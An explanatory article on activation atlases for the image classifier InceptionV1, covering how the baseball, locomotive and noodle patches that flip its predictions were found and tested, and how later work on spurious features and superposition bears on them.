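# The baseball patch that turns a grey whale into a great white shark for an image classifier

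## The classifier and the map of its activations

In March 2019 researchers at Google and OpenAI pasted a small photograph of a baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, and an image classifier changed its answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". They chose a baseball because a map of what the classifier had learned showed something like one among its evidence for sharks, and they wanted to test whether they had read the map correctly.

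Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) named this kind of map an activation atlas. Their article *Activation Atlas*, in the online journal Distill, explained how to make one and what it showed for a single network, InceptionV1.

### InceptionV1 and its activations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. InceptionV1 does this with a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the outputs of the previous layer, and training on labelled pictures sets the strengths of the connections. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network as GoogLeNet, which won the classification task in that year's ImageNet contest. The winning entry combined seven versions of the network and 144 crops of each picture, and its top five guesses left out the correct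 class 6.67% of the time. A single network with a single crop, which is closer to what the atlas describes, had an error rate of 10.07% on the same measure.

The contest drew its pictures from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the training set for 2012 to 2014 holds 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 images in each class. Every photograph has exactly one label, whatever else is in the frame. A great many of the pictures include people, but very few classes are about people, so the network gets no label for them. It can still use people as evidence for a hammer, a flute or a bow tie.

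Carter and colleagues treat each large block of InceptionV1 as one layer, from mixed3a, near the input, to mixed5b, the last before the class scores. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same detectors at every position of a coarse grid laid over the picture. At mixed4c, about halfway through, the grid has 14 × 14 positions with 512 neurons at each. At mixed5b it has 7 × 7 positions with 1,024 neurons at each. An activation vector lists how strongly each neuron of a layer fires at one position. One picture yields 49 activation vectors at mixed5b, each 1,024 numbers long.

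Very little happens after that. The network averages the 49 vectors and computes from the average one raw score, or logit, for each class. For a class c the calculation is:

logit_c = b_c + (1/49) · Σ (w_c · h_xy)

Here h_xy is the activation vector at position (x, y), w_c is a list of 1,024 weights that the network learned for the class, and b_c is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A given vector counts as much in the corner of the grid as in the middle, and an object that covers more of the grid contributes more terms to the sum.

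Finally, the softmax function turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, treat a logit as the amount of evidence for a class, and a probability as how likely the class is given all the evidence. Altering a picture can therefore raise the probability of "great white shark" either by adding evidence for sharks or by removing evidence for everything else.

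### From a million photographs to one map

The obvious way to find out what a network has learned is to study its neurons one at a time. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did this with feature visualization, which creates an image that excites a chosen part of the network. Many neurons gave recognizable results, such as one that responded to several kinds of ball, but others did not. One neuron in the layer mixed4e responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Neurons also seldom work alone. Carter and colleagues compare them to the letters of the alphabet, because we learn much less about English from letters than from the words people commonly build with them.

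Activation vectors correspond to words in this comparison. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, had already visualized whole vectors, position by position, for one picture at a time. This produces a grid of small images for each photograph. Nobody can compare a million such grids by eye, so the atlas organizes them.

To build one, Carter and colleagues ran a million randomly chosen training images through the network. For each image, they recorded the activation vector at one random position in the layer they wanted to map, avoiding the edges, where the border of the picture distorts the activations. This gave them a million points in a space of hundreds of dimensions.

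They then projected the points onto a plane with UMAP, a method of dimension reduction. The paper *UMAP* (2018) describes such methods as seeking a low-dimensional version of the data that "preserves relevant structure". Similar vectors land near each other in the atlas, though the projection keeps only some of the local structure of the original space. Then they drew a grid over the plane. For each cell, they averaged the original vectors of the points inside it and made a feature visualization of the average. The atlas is a sheet of these small icons, one for each cell that holds enough points.

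The icons are computed images, not photographs from the data. The optimization starts from random noise and uses the network's derivatives to change the pixels gradually, so that the image's activation vector h comes to resemble a target vector v, here the average of the cell. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency patterns that strongly activate the network but in which people can't recognize anything. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert suppress these patterns in part by randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image between steps, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.

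The usual quantity to maximize is the dot product h · v. Carter and colleagues use a variant:

(h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^n

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The expression equals the dot product multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between h and v, which is 1 when the two point the same way and falls towards 0 as they approach a right angle. With the plain dot product, an image can score well by exciting the neurons very strongly in only roughly the right proportions. For example, if h is twice as long as v but points 60 degrees away from it, its dot product with v is the same as that of an exact copy of v. With n = 4, the value in the authors' notebook *Simple Activation Atlas*, its score drops to a sixteenth of the copy's. The score is still proportional to the length of h, but a larger n reduces it more when h points away from v. This helps because the mix of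 neurons that fire together distinguishes a leaf from a snout better than the overall strength of the firing does. The authors also found that the icons improved when they first "whitened" the activation space, rescaling it so that a few strongly varying directions no longer dominated. They write that they do not fully understand why.

The atlas of mixed4c has recognizable regions. Animal heads blend into fur, then into legs and feet on various kinds of ground, and the ground blends into sand, beach and open water. Other regions show people, lettering, and round fruit sorted mostly by colour. With depth, the icons change from textures and simple patterns (mixed3b) to parts and materials that many classes share (mixed4c), and then to images close to the classes themselves (mixed5b). For example, sand and water both count towards the class "sandbar", and they occupy separate cells at mixed4c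 but are combined in a single cell by mixed5b.

### Attribution

That a cell counts towards a class is a further claim, and the icon alone does not establish it. The authors get it from attribution, an estimate of how much an activation vector raised or lowered the logit of a class. For a vector h at some position and a class c they compute:

attribution = h · ∇_h logit_c

The second factor is the gradient, which is the rate at which the logit would rise if a given neuron fired slightly more strongly. The formula multiplies each neuron's activation by its rate and adds up the results. Each cell in the atlas shows the average attribution of the vectors inside it, and its label is the class with the highest average.

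The attribution's reliability depends on the layer. At mixed5b the logit is a weighted sum of activations, as the equation for the logit shows, so the gradient is w_c / 49 and the attribution is exactly what the vector contributed to the logit. In earlier layers, more nonlinear steps lie between the vector and the logit, so the formula is a linear approximation that assumes the gradient stays the same as the activations shrink to zero. The attribution there also depends on the rest of the image, and averaging over a cell mixes these contexts. Carter and colleagues found that attributions in the early layers were small and the top classes fairly arbitrary.

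Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues had used the same approximation a year before. They thought no attribution method was clearly right and saw reason to think all the existing ones were somewhat wrong, because a network's output can depend on interactions among its inputs, which are lost when each input is assigned a share of the output. They made an exception for adjacent layers, where the mapping is essentially linear. The great white shark atlas that contains the baseball-like icon shows mixed5b, so this doubt hardly applies to it.

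Attribution also reveals associations that aren't visible in the icons. In the mixed4c atlas, the water cells count towards "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus", although their icons show no animals.

### Atlases of one class and of two

A full atlas has too many cells for someone who wants to know how the network recognizes one particular thing, so Carter and colleagues also made class activation atlases. They kept only the activation vectors that counted towards the chosen class and laid them out again, this time usually with t-SNE, an older dimension reduction method that gave them better results on the sparser data. In Carter (2019), *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, a post on Google's research blog, the atlas for "red fox" contains pointed ears and white snouts surrounded by red fur, as well as wooded and snowy backgrounds.

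Vectors can be filtered by rank or by magnitude. The rank filter keeps a vector only if the chosen class is the class it supports most. This lets in weak evidence, such as backgrounds, if it favours the class over all others. The magnitude filter keeps any vector that contributes a lot to the chosen class, even if it contributes more to another. The paper's example is a fish in the picture, which supports a class of fish most but is also good evidence for "snorkel".

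The choice of filter determines which evidence appears in a class's atlas. In the layer mixed4d, a group of cells that look like rows of windows counts strongly towards "fireboat" but more strongly towards "streetcar". A rank filter would remove the windows from the fireboat's atlas, and a magnitude filter would keep them. Finding evidence that counts more towards another class therefore requires the magnitude filter. Both filters use attribution and ignore the photograph's label, so an icon in the atlas of "great white shark" may come from photographs that contain no shark.

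The map for comparing two classes includes only the activation vectors that contribute strongly to either one. A cell's horizontal position is the difference between its attributions to the two classes, while t-SNE groups similar activations along the vertical axis. In the map of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", cells at the far left support "snorkel", cells at the far right support "scuba diver", and those in the middle support both about equally. The difference is the right quantity to plot because, under the softmax, the ratio of two classes' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits. At mixed5b, the horizontal axis shows how much each vector adds to that gap. Cells near the left or right edge may therefore show features that would tip the network from one class to the other.

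### Limits of the method

An atlas shows only activations that occurred in the sample. Carter and colleagues sampled activations from the training images because they wanted to know what the network had learned to recognize, and they found that 100,000 vectors were often sufficient in place of a million. But the network can produce combinations of activations that no sampled photograph produced, and the atlas doesn't show these. A hand-altered picture may well produce such combinations.

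Each icon also represents an average of the vectors in its cell. Distill's interactive atlas offers grids from 20 × 20 to 320 × 320 cells. A million vectors spread evenly would put 2,500 into each cell of the coarsest grid and about ten into each cell of the finest. A coarse cell can hide a rare feature or blend two different ones into an icon that matches neither. A cell also doesn't correspond to a single neuron. "Activation Atlas" describes a "detector" that responds to both baseballs and sharks' mouths, but the evidence for it from the atlas is a direction in a space of 1,024 neurons. A person decides that the icon looks like a baseball, and the icon doesn't settle whether the vectors behind it came from balls, open jaws or a mixture.

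The layout depends on settings that people choose. *Simple Activation Atlas* sets, among other things, the number of neighbours UMAP considers for each point, the distance measure, the treatment of outliers and the minimum number of vectors a cell needs to get an icon. Changing these settings or replacing UMAP with t-SNE produces a different map. Carter and colleagues also tried standard clustering algorithms, which group the vectors in the original space, and judged the resulting images worse and harder to interpret, though they call that judgement subjective. A smooth path across the map, such as from one piece of fruit to many or from a lone person to a crowd, is not necessarily smooth in the original space.

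Finally, the atlases are not aligned with one another. Similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers, and the authors found it hard to learn anything from comparing the atlases of two slightly different models. Learning whether another network shares a confusion seen in InceptionV1's atlas therefore requires testing that network directly.

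## Finding the baseball and testing it as a patch

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues compared the classes "grey whale" and "great white shark". Much of the evidence for the shark was expected, such as water and triangular fins. But one icon looked like the red stitching on a baseball, and the classes it was most strongly attributed to were various kinds of balls, with "baseball" the highest.

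For their comparisons, Carter and colleagues used a magnitude filter, which keeps vectors that count strongly towards "great white shark" even if they support another class more. The vectors behind this icon support "baseball" more, at least on average, so a rank filter would probably have hidden it. Carter and colleagues remark that they might never have seen the baseball if they had used rank instead.

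They guessed that a single detector responds both to the stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. They call such a detector a multi-use feature. The icon alone cannot confirm this guess, but the guess is easy to test. If it is right, adding a real baseball to a picture of a whale should raise the shark's logit relative to the whale's, and raise the "baseball" logit even more.

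### A small ball and a large one

Carter and colleagues pasted a photograph of a baseball onto an ImageNet picture of a grey whale. With a small ball, the top class changed from "grey whale" to "great white shark". As they enlarged the ball, the top class changed to "baseball".

Only the first change is clearly a mistake, because nothing in the picture is a shark. A picture that contains both a whale and a large baseball has no single correct label, and "baseball" is a reasonable answer. "Grey whale" is called the source class, the class the picture belongs to, and "great white shark" is called the target class, the wrong answer that the patch is meant to produce.

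Pasting a photograph instead of the icon also matters. An optimizer had made the icon to excite this part of the network, so the icon might have worked because of some detail that no person would notice. They chose the photograph only because it resembled the icon, so it tested whether people had read the icon correctly.

The ball's size matters because the network averages over the 49 positions of mixed5b, and a larger ball covers more of them. Szegedy and colleagues designed the network for 224 × 224 pixel pictures, so there is one position for every 32 pixels in each direction.

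Suppose that the ball covers k positions and that each covered position changes a logit by a fixed amount. These numbers are invented for illustration:

- grey whale: 12 − 0.2k
- great white shark: 9 + 0.5k
- baseball: 1.5 + 1.2k

The amount at each position is the ball's contribution to the class minus the contribution of whatever the ball covers.

| Positions covered (k) | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball | Top class |
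|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 1.5 | grey whale |
| 4 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 6.3 | grey whale |
| 5 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 7.5 | great white shark |
| 8 | 10.4 | 13.0 | 11.1 | great white shark |
| 10 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 13.5 | great white shark |
| 11 | 9.8 | 14.5 | 14.7 | baseball |

The classifier's top label is "grey whale" up to k = 4, "great white shark" from 5 to 10, and "baseball" from 11 onwards. The shark label comes first in the middle range because it starts far ahead of "baseball", even though each position of the ball adds more than twice as much to "baseball" as to "great white shark". Its lead over the next-highest label is largest at seven or eight positions, about 15% of the picture. Enlarging a patch like this beyond its best size weakens the attack.

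The shark's logit needs to start close behind the whale's. If it started at 5 instead of 9, the answer would go straight from "grey whale" to "baseball" at k = 8. The same would happen if the ball didn't raise the shark's logit and it stayed at 9. The need for a close start fits later experience with copy/paste attacks, which insert one natural image into another to cause a misclassification. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, concluded from earlier examples that these attacks are much easier when the source and target classes are related.

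In a real picture, the evidence varies from position to position. Positions at the edge of the ball mix leather with sea. In a large ball, some positions may contain only plain white leather, while a small ball can fit its whole seam into one or two positions. The vector at a position also depends on much more than its own square of 32 pixels, because the later layers draw on a large part of the picture. Covering the whale's back presumably reduces the evidence for "grey whale" more than covering open water does. The real curves will therefore bend where those in the example are straight, and the example explains only why the order whale, shark, baseball is possible.

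### The locomotive and the noodles

Two other comparisons gave similar results. In the map of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the snorkel side showed clear tubes and some bird-like creatures. The scuba side showed shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic, which also counted strongly towards "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues concluded that the network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to recognize a diver's air tanks. When they pasted a steam locomotive into a picture from the class "snorkel", the network's classification changed to "scuba diver".

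VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases* adds that "scuba diver" was still among the top five classes when the locomotive filled nearly half the picture. (The article describes the original photograph as one of a scuba diver, but its class was "snorkel".) We would expect this ranking if the locomotive keeps adding evidence for "scuba diver" as it grows. In the invented example, too, the shark stays second however large the ball becomes.

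The third pair was "frying pan" and "wok". In this map, something like noodles stood out on the wok side, with a strong attribution to "carbonara". Carter and colleagues added noodles to a picture of a frying pan to turn it into a "wok". This patch lowered the score of the original class less than the other patches had. They thought this made sense, because the noodle icons lay closer to the centre of the map, where the difference in attribution between the two classes is smaller.

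That is a useful check on the map because it tests how strong a patch should be, as well as which class it should favour. In the invented example, each position the ball occupies narrows the gap between whale and shark by 0.7, and the answer changes at five positions. If each position narrowed it by only 0.35, the change would take nine. Still, the comparison uses only one picture per pair, and the network may have been more confident about some pictures than others to begin with.

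The noodles may work for a different reason than the baseball. Carter and colleagues suspected that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans.

### Ten patches on a thousand pictures

A single picture proves little, since the researchers could have picked one that was easy to change, so they ran a larger test, for which Schubert did the numerical analysis. For each pair of classes, they took ten patches, including the one already shown, and pasted each into 1,000 training images of the source class. The three pairs gave thirty patches and 30,000 combinations of patch and picture, before counting different patch sizes and corners.

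The patches changed the classifier's answer to the target class in about 2 in 5 images. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when each patch was placed in the best of the four corners, at the most effective size.

This increase is small given the choice of four corners. If the corners were independent attempts, each with a 40% chance, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. The attempts are evidently far from independent, and success seems to depend mostly on the patch and the picture, and much less on the corner. This is plausible because the network averages over the grid, which gives a ball in one corner the same weight as a ball in another. The corner can still matter because it determines what the patch covers and what lies next to it.

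In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Olah and Schubert give two more success rates. Noodles in the corner of the image fool the model 45% of the time. Attacks that exploit an overloaded detector are often more effective, and some succeed up to 93% of the time. The baseball and the locomotive are attacks of this second type, but the announcement does not name the attacks that reached 93%, so the baseball may not be one of them.

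Success rates vary widely around the average. The 45% and 93% figures cannot both be averages over a full set of ten patches, because they add up to 138%, while three sets averaging 40% add up to only 120%. At least one of them must describe a single patch or count only the best corner and size. Either way, if some attacks succeed nine times out of ten and the overall rate is between 40% and 50%, others must fail most of the time. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that icons differ in how well they work as patches, that some do not work at all, and that not every pair of classes yields a patch.

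### What the controls rule out

Any patch hides part of the picture, and hiding the whale can be enough to stop the classifier from answering "grey whale". Suppose a blank square lowered the whale's logit by 0.7 for each position it covered and left the shark's at 9. The shark would then overtake the whale at five positions, as it does with the ball in the example, even though the square adds no evidence for sharks. The change of answer alone therefore doesn't show whether a patch adds evidence for sharks or only hides the whale.

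Carter and colleagues compared each attack with a patch of random noise. The noise covers as much of the whale as the baseball does, so if the baseball succeeds more often, covering part of the whale is not the whole explanation. The comparison is fair only if the noise is tried in the same corners and at the same sizes, because trying several placements and counting the best one raises the success rate of any patch, including a useless one.

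A baseball differs from noise in more than its stitching. It is also round, white and smooth, with a sharp outline, and it is a recognizable object. Comparing it with noise cannot show which of these properties leads the classifier to predict a shark. A plain white disc would test roundness and colour, and a baseball with its seams painted out would test the stitching. The icon's attribution pointed to many kinds of ball, so a tennis ball might also turn the whale into a shark. That would fit the idea of a shared detector but count against the explanation based on red stitching and pink gums. Photographs of unrelated objects, such as a shoe, would show how often any foreign object has this effect.

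Casper and colleagues, who later automated the search for such patches, used a stricter design in several respects. They measured success as the share of images that the network assigned to the target class with the patch, minus the share it assigned there without the patch. Without this subtraction, a whale that the network already classified as a shark could count as a success for the baseball. They placed patches at random positions and tested them on images from ImageNet's validation set, which is separate from the training set. As a control, they used patches cut from the centre of natural images of the target class. For the baseball, this would mean pasting in a piece of a real shark photo and measuring how much better it works than the baseball.

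Using training images in the Atlas test probably did not inflate its results. The network had learned the correct labels of these pictures, so it was likely to be more confident about them than about new ones, and a confident answer is harder to change. But the test did not measure the rate on new photographs. It also covers only InceptionV1, as the authors point out, and another network might have no detector that responds to both balls and sharks.

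### Patches made by optimization

By the time of the Atlas, researchers already had a much stronger way to fool a classifier with a small image. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, let an optimizer design the patch. They start with a patch p, paste it into a training picture x at a random location l with a random rotation and scale t, and measure the probability of the target class ŷ. They then adjust the pixels to increase it, and repeat this over many pictures. The final patch is:

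p̂ = arg max_p E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here A(p, x, l, t) is the picture with the patch in place, and E is the average over pictures, locations and transformations. Because of this averaging, the patch has to work on any background, and the attacker doesn't need to know the scene. In one demonstration, the network VGG16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. When Brown and colleagues put a printed sticker on the table, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

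They trained some patches on five ImageNet networks at once and others on a single network. They also trained patches on four networks and tested them on the fifth, to see whether a patch would fool a network they had no access to. They tested each patch size on 400 random test images, placing the patch at random locations. As a control they used a photograph of a real toaster, which did relatively poorly. This suggests that adding an ordinary object to a scene may be a weak way to make a classifier label the image as that object. Using a baseball to make it label the image as something else is harder still.

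Unlike a photograph, the patch can be changed at every pixel by the optimizer and need not look like anything. Brown and colleagues believe that because image classification allows one label per image, a network must pick out the most salient item in the frame, and that the optimizer exploits this by producing something more salient than any real object. The formula also helps avoid the problem that limits the baseball. The probability of "great white shark" falls whenever a competing logit rises, so maximizing that probability would steer the patch away from looking too much like a ball, which a photograph of a baseball inevitably does.

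Carter and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial patches are "far more effective" than their own, and they expect a different approach would be better for finding patches systematically. They value theirs because people designed them from an understanding of the model, and because the attacks seem to work at a higher level of abstraction. Before anyone knew to look for such patches, the atlas had also shown that they existed.

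Casper and colleagues give another reason to prefer natural images. An optimized patch that looks like something recognizable may still fool the network through patterns people don't notice, and only more testing can show whether it does. Nobody tuned the pixels of the baseball photograph against InceptionV1, so its effect is more likely to come from something people can see in it. This advantage shrinks if people try many photographs and keep the ones that work, because selection is a slow form of optimization. Testing ten patches per pair helps only to the extent that the researchers chose them before knowing how well they would work.

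## What kind of error the baseball exposes

The noodles and the baseball both changed the classifier's answer, but probably for different reasons. If Carter and colleagues are right, noodles often appear with woks in the training images, while the baseball's stitching activates a detector for the shark's teeth and gums.

### Context and resemblance

Suppose noodles appear in 20% of the wok photographs and 5% of the frying pan photographs (invented numbers again). The presence of noodles then multiplies the odds of "wok" against "frying pan" by four. Under the softmax, a classifier that fits its training pictures well should raise the "wok" logit relative to the "frying pan" logit by about ln 4, or 1.4, when it detects noodles. This makes it more accurate on pictures from the same collection, but pushes it toward the wrong answer when someone cooks noodles in a frying pan.

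A similar regularity linking baseballs to sharks is hard to imagine, but training also does little to correct a confusion between them. With the usual training method for a softmax classifier, the correction to a wrong class's logit is proportional to the probability the network gives that class. If a photograph of a baseball produces a logit of 20 for "baseball" and 10 for "great white shark", the shark's probability is about 0.00005, so the correction is tiny. The same photograph might produce a logit of only 4 for "grey whale". The shark logit would then be 6 higher than the whale logit, but this difference would matter only in a picture where those two classes compete.

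OpenAI's announcement lists relying on spurious correlations and reusing a feature between two classes as separate problems. Olah and Schubert found the noodles particularly interesting because noodles are correlated with the right answer but do not cause it. They saw the same structure in errors that people worry about more, such as unfairness and bias.

*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a medical case with this structure. A model trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token's position and the prevalence of pneumonia both differed between hospitals. Errors like this are hard to notice because the same correlation appears in a test set from the same hospitals, so a model that relies on it still scores well. They also affect ordinary pictures,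 such as those of frying pans with noodles in them, which are more common than pictures of a baseball floating beside a grey whale.

Casper and colleagues made a similar distinction among the patches that their automated search found for another ImageNet classifier. They attributed some patches, such as pictures of cats that make the network classify envelopes as cartons, to biases in the dataset, and others to things that the network represents as equivalent, such as black and white birds and killer whales. The two groups correspond to different failures of training. In the first, the network learns the wrong thing because its objective rewards it, while in the second, the objective is right but the network fails to reach a good solution.

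However, they sorted these cases by judgement, and wrote that the second group was "presumably" due to equivalence. In one attack, which made the classifier mistake one breed of dog for another, they could not tell whether brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass caused the change. The baseball raises the same difficulty, because its explanation relies on a resemblance that people noticed.

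### Whether the baseball is a spurious feature

A spurious feature is something a model uses as evidence for a class even though it is not part of what makes an image belong to that class. A baseball is a spurious feature for the shark class because it is not part of a shark, and no person would treat it as evidence of one.

The argument against calling this error a spurious correlation rests on the statistical definition, which is a correlation between two things with no causal link. If sharks and baseballs never appear together in the training images, there is no correlation to call spurious. The network correctly learned that teeth and gums indicate a shark, but its detector for them also responds to baseballs.

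Machine learning researchers seldom use the statistical definition. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers on spurious correlations and found a causal framing in only 12. In the rest, researchers judged correlations by other criteria, often more than one: whether they generalize to new data (126 papers), whether they are relevant to the task (104), whether they cause harm (80), and whether a person would use them (53).

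These standards rank the two patches differently. Both fail on relevance, because neither noodles nor baseballs are part of the object. By the same reasoning, another team in Bell and Wang's survey called flowers spurious for ImageNet's insect classes. But a person who sees a steaming heap of noodles in a blurry pan may well guess "wok", and the guess will often be right outside ImageNet too. The baseball is therefore more spurious than the noodles by the standard of human-likeness, although OpenAI's causal argument implies the reverse.

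The label is therefore defensible for the ball as an object in the picture, but misleading about the cause of the error. It suggests balancing the training set, which works for noodles by adding more photographs of them in frying pans. If the shark photographs contain no baseballs, there is no such imbalance to correct, and the network would have to learn to tell stitching from teeth, for example from pictures of baseballs beside other animals.

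### Checks that would separate the explanations

Three checks would help to decide between a shared detector and an association learned from context.

| Check | Result expected from a shared detector | Result expected from learned context |
|---|---|---|
| Count baseballs in the training images of sharks and grey whales | Few or none in either class | Clearly more among the sharks |
| Remove or recolour the stitching on the pasted ball | The shark's logit gains much less, even if the ball still scores highly as a baseball | The gain shrinks only about as much as the "baseball" logit does |
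| Suppress the shared direction inside the network | The ball loses its effect, and real sharks with open mouths lose evidence too | The ball loses its effect, and real sharks without a baseball keep their evidence |

The easiest check is to count the baseballs in the training images for grey whales and great white sharks. No ImageNet class has more than 1,300 training images, so one person could look through both classes in an afternoon. Finding no baseballs would nearly rule out the contextual explanation, but it would not show that the patch works because the ball resembles teeth.

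Altering the ball tests that resemblance. If a ball with blue stitching fools the classifier as well as one with red, the red and pink colouring cannot be the reason. The stitching is irrelevant if a ball without seams works just as well.

Suppression is the most informative of the three, because it connects the ball to the features of real sharks. Let d be a vector of length 1 pointing in the suspected direction. At each position of mixed5b, the researcher replaces the activation vector h with

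h′ = h − (h · d) d

and recomputes the logits. This removes whatever part of h points along d and leaves the rest. The averaged vector behind the baseball-like icon could supply d, but only after some cleaning. The neurons in this layer never have negative outputs, so all the averaged vectors partly point the same way, and removing one of them would weaken many unrelated features. Subtracting the overall average first would reduce this problem.

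Carter and colleagues don't report any of these checks, or how often noodles appear in images of woks and frying pans. Both explanations are plausible, but the patch tests alone cannot confirm them.

### Superposition

Later research on how networks store features suggests a third possibility: the network may have separate features for teeth and stitching whose directions overlap. Superposition is the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. The usual model treats an activation vector as a sum, h = Σ a_i f_i, in which f_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and a_i is the strength of that feature in the picture. To read feature j, a later layer takes the inner product of h with f_j:

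f_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (f_j · f_i)

The first term is the right answer, and the sum is interference from other features. In n dimensions, at most n directions can all be at right angles to each other, so with more than n features, some of the inner products must be nonzero.

Suppose the directions for teeth and stitching have an inner product of 0.3. A baseball with stitching of strength 10 and no teeth then gives a teeth reading of 10 × 0.3 = 3. A later neuron would respond to this if its threshold were 1, but not if it were 4. The suppression check would give an intermediate result, because removing the stitching direction would cut the reading for real teeth by only 9% (0.3 squared) but remove the ball's whole effect.

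Such sharing can help a network if the features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a case in which two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so a positive value means the first is present and a negative value means the second is. If each occurs independently in 1% of pictures, the scheme fails only in the one picture in 10,000 that contains both, because they cancel out. Reserving the dimension for one feature would lose the other in one picture in 100.

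### Experiments on superposition and attacks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that this interference may be the main reason tiny computed changes to an image can fool a network. An attacker can slightly raise many features that overlap with a target, and the small contributions add up.

They tested this first on toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. They trained 30 of these networks and varied how often the features were present, because rarer features lead to more superposition. They then attacked each network by changing its inputs by up to a tenth of the average input's size. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, and for one type of attack the correlation was about 0.99. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs made the networks more robust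 and also lowered their superposition.

For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. They could not measure superposition directly in these networks, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which break each activation vector into a few active features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately at the same number of active features, which they take as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. They acknowledge that these measures are indirect and that they could not change superposition in a real network to test the effect on its robustness.

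Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted attacks from the geometry of the class weights. Their simplest network compresses the evidence for each class into a limited number of dimensions, then adds it up. The most efficient small change that moves the answer from class j to class k pushes the activations along w_k − w_j, the difference between the two classes' weights. Attacks found by optimization closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

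They then trained vision transformers, another kind of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the class scores. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they measured how strongly the overlap between class weights correlated with the attacks' side effects on classes other than the source and target. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

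Greater robustness does not always come with less superposition, at least by the measure used in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025). Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues estimated the number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity was spread. Training against attacks increased this number up to twofold in two-class tasks and reduced it by up to 60% in ten-class tasks. In wider networks, such training tended to increase the number.

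Shi and colleagues advise caution about all three studies. In the control with no successful attacks, the network had more room relative to its classes, so the result does not show what less overlap would do in a network of fixed width. An autoencoder's reconstruction error may differ between networks for reasons other than superposition, and Bereska and colleagues' count also depends on how well the autoencoder recovers features. In their judgement, Shi and colleagues write, controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but it remains unresolved how common this is in ordinary deep networks. They also point out that a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition, for example if two features at right angles are both rotated away from the neurons' axes.

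### How much of this applies to the baseball

At mixed5b, the comparison map of whale and shark places each activation vector according to h · (w_shark − w_whale), divided by 49. Stevinson and colleagues use the same difference of class weights to predict an attack. The baseball is a natural object whose activations happen to point in the direction of this difference.

The attacks are otherwise quite different. These studies mainly concern small computed changes spread over the whole input, which work by adding up many weak overlaps, whereas a pasted baseball replaces part of the picture and could work through a single strong overlap. The networks also differ in how many dimensions they have for representing classes. ResNet18 has 512 for 1,000 classes, while InceptionV1 has 1,024, which is enough for the class weights to lie at right angles, although mixed5b may also carry many features finer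 than a class. Stevinson and colleagues also found similar interference without a narrow layer when strong regularization made a network use only a few of its dimensions.

Features that overlap because the network lacks room also need not look alike. In the synthetic task, features that often occurred together took up directions that interfered less. Teeth and stitching almost never occur together, so they could share a direction with little harm, but so could teeth and a typewriter. In the image classifiers, however, similar classes such as cat and dog did lie closer together, as the resemblance explanation suggests. The baseball-like icon contributes most to the classes for various kinds of ball. This is consistent with a detector for a shared look, but equally consistent with a separate feature for balls that overlaps by accident with the feature for teeth.

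## Finding such patches with less human work

Someone has to search an activation atlas by eye to find a possible patch. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, each comparison needs its own map, and an atlas takes from several minutes to several hours to compute. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues acknowledged that a systematic search would probably need a different approach. Between 2020 and 2023, other researchers automated more and more of the work, starting with describing single neurons.

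### Describing neurons automatically

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described neurons with logical formulas. They studied a ResNet18 trained to classify scenes, using photographs in which people had outlined and labelled the objects. For each of the 512 neurons in the last layer before the class scores, a program marked the regions where the neuron fired most strongly. It then searched for the combination of labels, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that best matched those regions. For one neuron, it found "water or river, and not blue". The network's weights showed which neurons contributed most to each class. A neuron that contributed to "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the network's answer from "corridor" to "clean room".

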